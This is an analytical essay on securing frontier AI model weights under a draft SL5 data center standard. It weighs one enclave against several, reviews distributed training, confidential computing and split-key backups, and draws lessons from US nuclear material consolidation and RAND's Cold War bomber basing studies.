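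Some of these costs depend on the number of chips, so they don't favor concentration. At 100 kilowatts a rack, a gigawatt of computing fills 10,000 racks, and the developer has to shield every rack whether they are on one campus or five. Shielding the buildings costs somewhat more in a dispersed layout, because five square, single-story halls need about 2.2 times as much outside wall as one such hall with the same total floor area, though the roof and floor areas are the same. Each site also needs its own entrances, alarm systems and guards, as well as its own set of most of the highly vetted staff who must be present in each protected area.

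Secure chips will be scarce at first. Under the draft, a chip in an enclave has to do the following:

- prove its identity and what software it is running
- keep the computer it is plugged into from reading its memory
- encrypt what it sends to other chips
- resist physical tampering

Designers need years to add such features, and developers have to ask for them before the design is final. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory protection still depends on a secure part of the server's main processor, and the security of commercial chips generally doesn't cover physical attacks. Every layout needs the same improved chips, but as long as there are only enough for one or two campuses, developers can't equip five full-sized ones.

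IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that AI data centers also depend on some components made in China, which leaves them open to tampering in the supply chain. It recommends that governments identify these components and move their production elsewhere.

The draft gives no costs. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author on RAND's 2024 study, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo thinks nobody is likely to build one without US government support. The government would own the facilities and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with some national laboratories. It would first pay for small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones from scratch.

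Nevo's figure doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the data center, and an ordinary gigawatt campus already costs $30–50 billion. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how much a second SL5 site would add. If the walls, guards and other items needed at every site cost $500 million per site, for example, splitting a $40 billion campus among five sites would add $2 billion, or 5%, which a developer could afford. If they cost $5 billion per site, the split would add $20 billion, or half the campus's original price.

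Lead times are probably a stronger constraint than money. The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Six months is too short to rebuild a data hall as a shielded enclosure or design a new chip, so only sites prepared years in advance could meet that deadline. A developer that wants the option of five SL5 sites has to pay for much of the work at all five before it knows whether it will need any. Inference-only centers could come sooner, since RAND says companies can build them with proven technology.

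In the 2025 talk, Thiergart gave another reason to keep the design small, which is that more complex systems give attackers more ways in. Thiergart argued that developers would have to simplify their systems radically to reach SL5. Extra sites make that harder because each adds its own links, suppliers and couriers.

### The case for a second enclave

If a developer is allowed to read the weights of its best model in only one enclave, a strike, fire or flood there stops all use of that model. The draft is written for a situation in which the developer would be relying on the model to do its research.

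Thiergart worries about this kind of interruption, though from sabotage rather than bombs. Once AI speeds up AI research, a developer that loses time at the wrong moment might never catch up with its rivals. Thiergart says nobody knows whether a delay would have to last days, weeks or months to have that effect. A spare enclave that could take over within a day or two would be extremely valuable in that case.

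Rebuilding could also be slow. According to a study described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, China would probably delay shipments of generators, transformers and other parts needed to repair damaged American data centers, particularly if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence.

The draft lists availability as one of its three objectives, along with confidentiality and integrity, but says little about how to achieve it. It recommends several suppliers for critical components but has no rule for the loss of a whole site. This may be because version 0.1 covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. The complete SL5 Standard will build on existing US government requirements for high-security systems, which draw on NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls. The catalog's baseline for high-impact systems includes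 controls for an alternate storage site and an alternate processing site. If the complete standard keeps both controls, it will require a second location.

Availability also depends on the links between facilities. Putting two encryption devices in a row makes a link harder to spy on, but traffic stops if either device fails. If each device is down 0.1% of the time, the link is down for about 17 hours a year. Adding a second pair in parallel would cut that to about two minutes a year, as long as failures were independent. The draft identifies the design of such backups as an open question. During an outage, the enclave could keep working, but researchers at a distant office would lose contact with it.

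The first extra enclave brings most of the benefit. If each site has the 10% chance of loss used earlier and the risks are independent, a second enclave cuts the chance of losing every enclave from 10% to 1%. A third cuts it by only another 0.9 percentage points, to 0.1%. But each added enclave gives burglars and corrupt guards about as many new opportunities as the one before. For a developer worried about both theft and the loss of every enclave, this favors two or three enclaves over one or twenty, provided they are far enough apart and each has enough chips to be useful alone.

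Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether long-distance links can be secure against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and they invite evidence that might change their requirements. If such links turn out to be secure enough, developers could train across enclaves without couriers.

But the bandwidth limit is meant to hold even if every other defense fails, and a fast link between enclaves would lose that guarantee because its safety would depend on the encryption and the computers at both ends. Two enclaves joined this way would be more like a single enclave with two perimeters to guard. Since nobody can take back stolen weights, the draft's ban seems reasonable until there is good evidence that the links can withstand such an attacker.

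### What other security documents say about several sites

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft titled *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) on July 27, 2026, and accepted comments until September 25. The draft describes training across several data centers as an established practice with clear advantages. Using several sites gets around the limits on power and cooling at any one of them, makes better use of chips and helps a training run survive failures. The draft gives the example of Microsoft, which has connected distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can train a model together almost in real time.

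They also list this kind of training as a threat. They write that connecting data centers exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept the traffic or secretly insert themselves between the two ends. Dedicated cables reduce the problem, but they still run long distances outside any site's fence.

Guo and Tomlinson offer no remedy specific to these links. Some of their general advice would help, such as requiring every user and device to prove its identity repeatedly, and using confidential computing. They also mention that some high-security data centers can limit how fast data passes through their gateways, but they give no figures and don't discuss how this would affect training across sites.

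The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves out the perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, most of which NIST plans to address in related work. Extra sites add most to the work of defense in those areas, so a developer can't use the draft to decide whether to have one site or ten.

NIST's more relaxed treatment of connected sites doesn't contradict the SL5 draft, because the two cover different kinds of data centers. NIST describes facilities that answer requests from outside users and exchange data with other companies' systems, while the SL5 Network has no outside connections.

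The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train frontier models, and concludes that the standards weren't designed for AI training. It focuses on data centers with one owner and one tenant, and its executive summary doesn't discuss how several sites should work together.

The analysis finds that existing standards don't adequately protect checkpoints, which it describes as both a way to recover a training run and a portable copy of the model. A developer that follows those standards and sends checkpoints to a second site may therefore be creating a poorly protected copy that thieves could steal. The analysis also finds that most standards focus on traffic entering and leaving a data center, whereas training produces enormous traffic between the chips inside it, often too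 much to inspect. When a run spans two sites, some of that uninspected traffic travels outside the data center.

### How far companies are from SL5

Companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to rely on estimates. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were around SL2 or SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were still well below the rest.

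Other assessments from around the same time were similar. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan would allow full use of a frontier model while protecting it from a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. The study that TIME reported on found that neither data centers nor AI developers could stop attackers at that level from stealing weights. Developers may have improved their security since then, so these assessments are better evidence of their earlier security than of their current security.

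The developers' public promises also fell far short of SL5. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass casualty event, and OpenAI had committed to no specific security level even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company can do more than it promises, but Nevo notes that competition discourages any one company from spending heavily on security while its rivals don't.

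Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though being named in it doesn't mean they endorse it. It is also uncertain whether a company could sell access to a model protected at this level. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open problem whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. Under the draft, a developer's own staff can use the model from inside the SL5 Network, but paying customers are outside it.

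## Ways to use many sites without a readable copy of the weights at each

Four techniques could give a developer some of the resilience of many sites without raising the risk of theft as much. Low-communication training makes it easier for distant sites to train together, but each site still holds the whole model. Dividing the weights among sites, or running them on chips that hide them from the operator, reduces what a thief can take from a working site. Encrypted backups protect against losing the model, but a site that holds only an encrypted backup can't run it.

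### Training that communicates rarely

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and slightly adjust the weights. Sites that train one model in the ordinary way have to combine their adjustments after every step. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site take many steps alone first. It descends from federated learning, a way to train on data that stays on people's own devices, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026). One round works as follows:

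1. All M sites start with the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for H steps. Site m ends with the weights θ_m.
3. Each site sends out the difference, θ_old − θ_m.
4. A coordinator averages the M differences to get Δ, and every site moves to θ_new = θ_old − αΔ.

If α is 1, the new weights are the average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo's developers got better models by adding momentum, which carries some of the previous rounds' movement into the current one.

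The sites exchange data only once every H steps, so traffic falls by a factor of H. DiLoCo's developers found that intervals of up to 500 steps caused only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a centralized run. A developer with a handful of campuses would be near the low end of that range.

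*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that also stops the sites from waiting for one another. The sites exchange one of the model's 24 fragments at each step, so the links carry a steady flow of data instead of bursts. A central synchronizer merges the fragments from whichever sites have reported, and a site that drops out catches up later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups of chips spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can shrink when chips fail and grow again when they recover.

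*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that its method needed 0.84 gigabits per second across eight simulated data centers, where conventional training needed 198. Models trained in the two ways averaged 64.1% and 64.4% on a set of benchmarks. Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. These results look better than Epoch AI's factor of 1.5, but benchmark scores of small models are imprecise and could hide a loss of that size.

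*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest training run over the ordinary internet. About 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. They alternated between 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchanging updates. They sent only the largest 1 in 64 of the changes to the weights, rounded to two bits each, which made each exchange 146 times smaller than sending every change in full. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text.

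LLaMA 2 was far behind the frontier by then. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models. Frontier developers that train across several sites have mostly used very fast links instead. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* lists Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained on several clusters, and quotes Microsoft's claim that its AI network carries up to 400 terabits per second. A link that fast could move a 2-terabyte model in 0.04 seconds.

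The main security benefit of the DiLoCo family is that sites can train together over slower links, which would also slow down anyone stealing the weights. Suppose a trillion-parameter model is trained under an outbound limit of 1 MB per second, as in the earlier SL5 examples. With Lidin and colleagues' compression, each site would send about 27 GB per exchange. This would require about 22 MB per second if sites exchanged every 21 minutes, as in their run, but only about 1.4 MB per second if sites exchanged every 500 steps and each step lasted 40 seconds, as theirs did. The lower rate is close to the limit, but it assumes that heavy compression and rare exchanges work together at a scale where nobody has reported trying them.

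Even so, the updates alone would exceed the limit, leaving no room for the model's answers. A guard program can check whether outgoing text looks like text, but it would have trouble telling stolen weights from legitimate updates because both are long lists of numbers. The updates also need protection, since an eavesdropper who knew the starting weights and recorded every exchange could rebuild the model.

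Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day by courier. This compression would cut each delivery from 2 TB to 27 GB, which fits on a memory card. But at 40 seconds per step, a day contains about 2,160 steps, more than four times the 500-step interval at which the loss of quality was small.

None of this reduces the number of readable copies. Every site in a DiLoCo run holds the whole model, and the synchronizer keeps another version of it, so a thief at any of them gets a nearly current model. But if a site burns down, the rest can keep training. The synchronizer runs on very reliable processors, but a bomb could still destroy it, so a developer would want a spare at a different site.

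### Fresh weights for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts often takes more computing than adjusting the weights, and it is easy to spread over distant sites because the sites don't need to communicate with one another. But each site needs a recent copy of the model. Attempts can usually come from a version two to five training steps old, according to Epoch AI, but attempts from older versions are of little use.

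Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (*INTELLECT-2*, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model in this way on computers that anyone could volunteer. Their system sent the full weights to every volunteer through relay servers, each of which kept the last five versions. This did no harm because they were going to publish the model anyway, but a secret model could be stolen from any relay server or volunteer's computer.

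*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that sending the weights took an average of 14 minutes per round in that run, and describes a way to send far less. The sites that generate attempts store each weight in a 16-bit format that can't record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.01, the smallest recordable change is about 0.00004, but one step of reinforcement learning typically moves it by about 0.000003. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which the small changes add up. In the 16-bit copy, about 99% of the weights stay the same at each step, so the trainer can send only the other 1%. The receiving sites end up with exactly the same weights as if they had downloaded the whole file.

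This already works on large commercial models. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* cites a trillion-parameter model whose full file is 1,024 GiB (about 1.1 terabytes) and whose average update is 20.3 GiB. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trained its Composer 2 model on "3 (sometimes 4) different clusters around the world", according to Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*. Fireworks sold Cursor the system for this, so it has a commercial interest in presenting it well. The clusters rebuilt the weights from a shared chain of updates in cloud storage, with no direct link to the trainer. This is convenient for operators, but a thief who got into the storage and could read a full copy and the updates that follow it could rebuild the weights too.

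Small updates don't fit easily under an SL5 bandwidth limit either. At 1 MB per second, a 20.3 GiB update takes about six hours to leave the trainer's enclave. The trainer could take only a few steps in that time before the attempts were too old. The sites that generate attempts send back only text and scores, so they could work under a much lower limit. The simplest solution is to put the trainer and the generating chips in one enclave, but then the run depends on one site again.

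### Dividing the layers among sites

A language model consists of dozens of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. A developer can put the first fifth of the layers at one site, the next fifth at another, and so on, so that no single site holds a complete model. Engineers call this way of splitting a model pipeline parallelism and routinely use it inside data centers.

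Splitting the model across sites adds delay. For each token, intermediate results have to pass through all five sites and back to the first. If neighboring sites are 1,000 kilometers apart, light in the fiber takes 5 milliseconds per hop, or 25 for the whole circuit. This limits a single answer to 40 tokens per second, even if the computing takes no time. At 100 milliseconds per hop, which is typical between continents, the limit is two tokens per second. The sites can work on many answers at once, so their total output suffers less, but a user waiting for one long chain of reasoning would notice the delay.

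Training tolerates delay better, because each site can work on one batch while the next is on its way. *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) found that large models keep most of their training efficiency with 100 milliseconds of delay. Slow links also hurt efficiency less in larger models, because computation grows faster with model size than the traffic between layers does.

That traffic is still heavy compared with text. Each layer of Covenant-72B passes on 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is 16 KB, about 4,000 times as much as the token's text. A site limited to 1 MB per second could pass on only 61 tokens per second. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) reduced the traffic by up to 99% by designing the model so that these numbers compress well, and trained billion-parameter models over links as slow as 80 megabits per second. With a 99% reduction, the limited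 site could pass on about 6,100 tokens per second.

Dividing the weights makes theft harder but makes the model easier to disable, because losing any one part stops it. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping each part at two sites. With five parts at ten sites, and the earlier annual risks of 2% for theft and 10% for destruction at each site, a thief collects all five parts about once in 10 million years. The chance of losing both copies of some part is 4.9%, which is half the risk of a single campus but much higher than the 1 in 100,000 chance of losing five complete copies. The theft figure assumes that the thief has to break into each site separately, and dividing the weights gives no protection against an administrator who can log in to all ten.

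Even a thief who does break in separately can be patient and collect one part this year and another the next. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, try to prevent this by changing the parts continually. Suppose that one site multiplies its outputs by a matrix V and the next multiplies its inputs by a matrix U. At regular intervals, the two sites agree on a random invertible matrix T. The first replaces V with VT, the second replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T. The model works as before, because

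(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

But a V stolen today doesn't fit a U stolen next week, after many more such changes. In tests on two models of up to about a billion parameters, 10,000 changes had almost no effect on the output. Making a change every 30 seconds increased the running time by about 3% and the memory the chips needed by 10%.

Long and colleagues also tested whether a thief could repair mismatched parts by further training, and found that this took at least 60% of the computing needed to train the model from scratch. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) defines the stricter goal of this line of research, a model that nobody can extract for less than the full cost of training it. The experiment had a mismatch at every layer, whereas a model divided among five sites has mismatches at only four boundaries, which might take much less computing to repair.

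The method was designed for strangers who pool their computers and don't trust one another, and it assumes any attacker controls only a small share of the machines. Long and colleagues simulated it on single machines and didn't test attacks that measure a computer's timing or other leaks. For a single developer, the changing matrices would mainly help against thieves who break in and leave. A thief who stays inside the first site until an accomplice has reached the last can copy all the parts at the same moment. The method also prevents anyone from examining the complete weights for signs of dangerous behavior, which some developers would find unacceptable.

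### Chips that hide the weights from their operator

Confidential computing leaves the whole model at each site but tries to make it unreadable to the people there. The weights stay encrypted on disk, on the network and in the server's main memory. The AI chip decrypts them inside itself, computes with them, and encrypts whatever it sends out. Before the developer gives a chip the key, the chip has to prove its state, a process called attestation:

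1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with that key.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and the fingerprint against a list of approved software.
4. If both match, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read.

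A dishonest administrator who changes the software also changes the fingerprint, so the chip doesn't receive the key. This protection would be most useful in rented data centers, where the landlord's staff control the servers, because a developer could use ten such sites without having to trust the administrators at any of them.

Even with confidential computing, an AI developer would have to trust site operators not to open the machines. The weights are unencrypted in the chip's circuits and attached memory during computation, and chipmakers don't claim that current commercial designs protect them from someone with physical access. This is probably because chipmakers sell the feature to cloud customers who worry about the cloud company's software and other tenants, and few of those customers expect anyone to take a server to a laboratory. Someone who does can probe the wiring, disturb the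 power supply to cause errors that help the attack, or measure the chip's electrical emissions for months. Seals and sensors against these attacks would make every chip more expensive and harder to repair.

According to IAPS, AI chips are probably poorly defended against measurement of their emissions, and outside researchers have trouble checking because the designs are secret. Encryption also gives thieves something smaller to steal. IAPS considers weights unusually easy to defend because they are so large, but a typical decryption key is 32 bytes. An operator who relies on encryption and guards the encrypted files less carefully therefore loses the protection that size provided.

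Approved software can also leak the weights. For example, one permitted operation might copy part of the weights into a working area, and another might send that area's contents to the server. Each is harmless alone, but together they export the model. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips have no defense against such combinations and describe two possible ones. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, doesn't trust the server's main processor and has the AI chip's built-in software check the order of its tasks. Alternatively, a developer could restrict the chip to a few large programs after verifying that they can't leak weights, alone or in combination. This needs no help from the chipmaker but makes the developer's software more complicated.

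A stronger version would be a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device for holding weights. Banks keep cryptographic keys in similar modules, which sign or decrypt data without revealing the key. Those modules only have to protect a few bytes and do a little arithmetic, while a weight module would have to hold terabytes and either do the model's enormous computations inside its sealed case or pass the weights safely to chips that do. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities and developing a secure weight module eighth.

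If every site uses the same chip, a flaw in its design exposes the model at all of them at once. Attestation also makes the sites depend on a key server. Chips that restart after a power cut need their keys again, so a strike on the only key server could keep ten undamaged sites from resuming work. The developer therefore needs several key servers, which gives attackers more places to steal the key.

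### Encrypted backups and split keys

A backup doesn't have to be readable until somebody needs it. The developer can encrypt the weights, store copies at several sites, and split the key into n shares so that any k of them can recover the key but k − 1 reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key this way in 1979.

The simplest case is k = 2. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The first holder gets the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13), the third (3, 16), and so on. Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. With only one point, the line could cross the axis anywhere, so every key is equally likely. For k = 3, the developer uses a parabola, and in general a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems use very large numbers and a form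 of arithmetic that wraps around, because ordinary arithmetic would reveal partial information about the key.

The choice of k decides how much protection goes to secrecy and how much to survival. This table assumes five holders, each with a 2% chance of having the share stolen and a 10% chance of losing it, all independent:

| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the developer loses the key |
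|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | about 1 in 1.3 million | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | about 3 in a billion | 41% |

The thief also needs a copy of the encrypted file. Both the 2-of-5 and 3-of-5 schemes are less likely to result in theft or loss than a single holder with a 2% chance of theft and a 10% chance of loss.

Holders don't have to be at data centers, which helps make their risks independent. If any three of five shares can recover the key, a developer could put at most two in any one country. No government could then seize enough shares at home to recover the key, and losing every share in one country would still leave three. Five executives on the same floor would provide much less protection. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, uses this kind of arrangement for a backup of the system's master signing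 key. Seven people in different countries hold shares, and any five can restore the backup.

The key is most vulnerable during recovery, when all of it exists on one machine and whoever controls that machine can copy it. The holders could release their shares only after attestation shows that the receiving chip is running the approved recovery software. They also need to rehearse the recovery, because a share on a forgotten or broken card is effectively lost. A thief who copies the encrypted file can wait for a mistake, though a frontier model loses much of its value within a few years.

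A restored model needs chips to run on, and chips take much longer to replace than weights. The surviving site must also be secure enough to hold a readable copy, so the developer has to prepare the site before a disaster.

### How the four methods compare

| Method | After the loss of one site | What a thief at one site gets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-communication training | The other sites keep training | The whole model, nearly current | Proven at 12 billion parameters across Google's regions and 72 billion over the internet, but not at frontier scale |
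| Divided weights | The model stops unless another site holds the same part | One part, which doesn't work alone | Developers have trained models of several billion parameters this way; changing matrices exist only in small simulations |
| Confidential computing | The other sites keep running if they can still get keys | Encrypted weights, or the whole model if the thief can break into a chip | On sale for protection against software attacks; protection against physical attack is years away |
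| Encrypted backup with a split key | The model survives, but needs a secure site with chips | An encrypted file and perhaps one share of the key | Usable now |

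## Earlier cases: nuclear material, bomber bases and government data

AI developers have been choosing sites for only a few years, so there is little evidence about how their choices turn out. Governments have been making similar choices for much longer. The United States gathered nuclear material at fewer sites to protect it from thieves, and studied whether spreading its bombers over more bases would protect them from a Soviet attack. Ukraine copied government data abroad as Russia invaded.

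### Gathering nuclear material at fewer sites

In 2007 the US Department of Energy kept plutonium and uranium for nuclear weapons at ten sites in eight states. All ten held Category I material, the most dangerous grade, which includes finished weapons and the larger quantities of material that could make one. After September 11, 2001, the department several times revised the size and skill of the terrorist force that each site had to be able to defeat, which made guarding the material much more expensive. *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, cites a forecast that securing and storing the material at one site, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, would cost $464 million over eight years. The department wanted to reduce the number of sites from ten to five.

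Planning took longer than expected. After nearly two years, the committee in charge had drafted only two of its eight plans. It had gone through three chairs in its first year, and it was unclear who could approve its plans. A law also barred the department from sending plutonium to its chosen storage site in South Carolina until it told Congress how it would dispose of the material. GAO had earlier found that the Hanford site in Washington state planned to ship plutonium in a form the South Carolina site had no plans to store.

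The department did remove all Category I and II material from two sites. Sandia National Laboratory in New Mexico shipped out the last of its material in February 2008, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Most sensitive nuclear material removed from Sandia* (2008). Livermore finished in September 2012, on schedule and two years ahead of the original target. *Overview of the De-Inventory Effort at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Riley, 2013) describes five years of work on about 1,700 items, nearly all of which needed processing before shipment.

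The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material* (2012) reports an expected saving of about $30 million a year in security costs, roughly half the average annual cost forecast earlier. ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Completes De-Inventorying Effort* (2014) puts the potential saving at $40 million. Both figures are forecasts, and Livermore also had to pay its guards about $15.2 million in bonuses, $50,000 each, to stay until the material was gone.

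Livermore was less secure until the material was gone. The department canceled planned security upgrades there, spent the money on the removal, and held the site to an older, easier standard. In April 2008, government inspectors gave the site's guard force the lowest possible rating even against that standard, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2009).

The department never got down to five sites. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2017) lists eight that still held Category I or II material, the original ten minus Sandia and Livermore. One of the eight was Los Alamos, which the five-site plan would have emptied but which instead received some of Livermore's material. The department is now partly reversing the reduction at Livermore. In May, NNSA (2026), the agency within the department that runs the weapons laboratories, published a decision to use more fissile material for research there. The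 proposal would raise the plutonium building from Category III back to Category II (Department of Energy, 2026).

Having fewer sites didn't guarantee good security. In July 2012, three trespassers got into the protected area of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, one of the five sites the department had chosen to keep, and work there stopped for two weeks. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "troubling displays of ineptitude in responding to alarms" and failures to maintain critical equipment.

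### How well the comparison with nuclear material holds

Model weights are like nuclear material in that theft from one site can do great harm, however well the other sites are guarded. The case for few sites is in one respect stronger for weights, because a thief who copies them at any site gets the whole model, while a thief who empties one vault gets only the plutonium stored there. Livermore could continue some research after 2012 by keeping only small amounts of nuclear material, divided among six areas so that the total stayed below the Category II limit. A developer can't make a site safe by keeping less of a model there, unless it divides the weights so that no site can run the model alone.

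Removing weights is much easier than removing plutonium. A developer can delete a copy in minutes, without special trucks or years of weak security in the meantime. But it can't easily prove that no copy remains. An inventory can reveal a theft of plutonium because less of it is left, whereas copying weights leaves the original intact. Even for nuclear material, the department's central records were typically 6 to 18 months old, and when the committee asked the sites directly, it found uranium at one of them with no disposal plan. A developer that wants to reduce its copies would also have to find them all first.

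The comparison is weakest for weights in daily use. The department had about 50 metric tons of plutonium and 375 metric tons of highly enriched uranium that it no longer needed for weapons, and locking up surplus material interrupts little work. Material that scientists still used was harder to give up. Riley reports that Livermore had to train staff to do high-security work at Los Alamos, in Nevada and in Idaho. A frontier developer's researchers and customers use its most valuable weights every day, so its staff would probably press for exceptions.

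Nevo's plan for government-owned SL5 data centers draws directly on this system, following the arrangement at some national laboratories. Livermore is one of those laboratories, and its record suggests that government ownership isn't enough to keep a site secure. Seven months before the inspectors failed its guards, the local federal office overseeing it had rated its security satisfactory in every respect.

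### Spreading bombers over more bases

In the early 1950s, the US Air Force planned to keep most of its roughly 1,600 medium bombers and reconnaissance variants on 30 bases in the United States, and to fly them to bases nearer the Soviet Union once a war began. It asked RAND to study where to base the bombers.

One obvious way to protect them was to put fewer on each base. RAND's *The Cost of Decreasing Vulnerability of Air Bases by Dispersal* (1952) estimates what it would cost to base a new wing of 30 heavy bombers at three bases about 20 miles apart:

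| | One base | Three bases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial investment | $287.1 million | $343.6 million |
| Bombers' share of that | $121.2 million | $121.2 million |
| Annual running cost | $54.3 million | $65.9 million |
| Staff | 4,426 | 6,053 |
| Bombers left after one atomic bomb hits a base | 0 | 20 |

The bombers were the largest expense and cost the same either way, as a developer's chips would. About two thirds of the extra investment went to duplicate runways, buildings and housing, because each base had to be able to keep fighting if the other two were destroyed. Staff numbers rose by 37%, a larger percentage increase than the cost. An AI developer would have more reason than the Air Force to worry about extra staff, since each additional person with access to the weights might steal them.

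Two years later, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared four ways to base the same type of bomber during a war:

- overseas, close to Soviet targets
- overseas, but farther back
- in the United States, with tanker aircraft refueling the bombers in flight
- in the United States, with short stops at overseas bases to refuel

They modeled a nuclear war in which each side attacked the other, and calculated the cost of destroying the same set of targets with each system. The total included tankers, supplies and defenses, as well as the bombers that the Soviet Union would destroy in the air and on the ground. An overseas base that looked cheap in peacetime could therefore be very expensive.

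The fourth system, in which bombers made short refueling stops at overseas bases, came out best. A bomber would spend only two or three hours at a base near enemy territory, and the enemy wouldn't know which bases were occupied. Bombers stationed overseas were too easy to destroy on the ground. Refueling in the air kept bombers safe at home, but made a campaign against Soviet industry cost 3.2 times as much as refueling on the ground. Moving the overseas bases farther back was the worst choice, because it added flying costs and gave hardly any protection against atomic attack.

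The best protection for bombers based in the United States was to get them into the air before an attack arrived. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a surprise attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85% of the medium bombers on American bases. They put losses at under 20% with adequate warning.

Dispersal worked less well for bomber bases because the enemy could cancel the benefit of doubling the bases by doubling its bombs. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) supports a planned increase from 29 to 55 bases, mainly because the enemy would then need a larger raid, which radar operators would be more likely to notice. But it rejects dispersal as the main defense and finds that even 330 bases wouldn't be enough. Trying to match Soviet bombs with new bases "would be an expensive race that we would surely lose." The report instead recommends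 about fifty measures, including better radar, faster takeoffs, shelters and spare airfields, which together would cost about 5% of planned spending on the bomber force and its defense.

The Air Force was already moving toward the system that Wohlstetter and colleagues preferred, and by 1956 it was carrying out some of the later recommendations. The Soviet Union never attacked the bases, so these results are untested calculations. They also depended on the weapons of the time. Wohlstetter and Hoffman, two members of the same team, warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that the defenses recommended for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against missiles that arrived with essentially no warning.

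### How well the comparison with bombers holds

RAND's best defense was to have the bombers elsewhere when an attack came. Data centers can't move, but a developer can move its work. With 15 minutes' warning and a fast enough link, it could send its latest checkpoint to another site and continue there if that site had spare chips. Spare capacity therefore gives a developer some of the protection that evacuation gave the Air Force.

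Adding sites faster than an attacker can add weapons looks even harder for data centers than it was for bomber bases in one respect. An attacker can aim 20 more Shahed drones at each new site for about $700,000, far less than the fences and gatehouses alone cost at even a small one. But a drone may stop only one hall, whereas an atomic bomb could wreck nearly everything on an air base. Splitting a campus is therefore likely to help for longer against drones than splitting a bomber wing did against atomic bombs, but it has the same weakness against an enemy that can keep adding weapons.

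RAND's method of comparing systems applies to AI data centers better than its choice of bases does. A developer could compare layouts with the same total budget by how much useful computing each would have left after an attack, then repeat the calculation for a stronger attacker than it expects. RAND's planners counted surviving fuel, crews and bombs as well as bombers, and a developer would similarly need to count power, cooling, staff and the servers that hold decryption keys, as well as chips.

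AI strategists already draw on the Cold War. Mazarr's argument against leaving data centers vulnerable resembles RAND's 1956 warning that a large but unprotected bomber force would invite attack, because the enemy could win only by striking first. The parallel is incomplete because surviving data centers cannot be used to retaliate as surviving bombers could. They could deter an attack only by making it less useful to the attacker.

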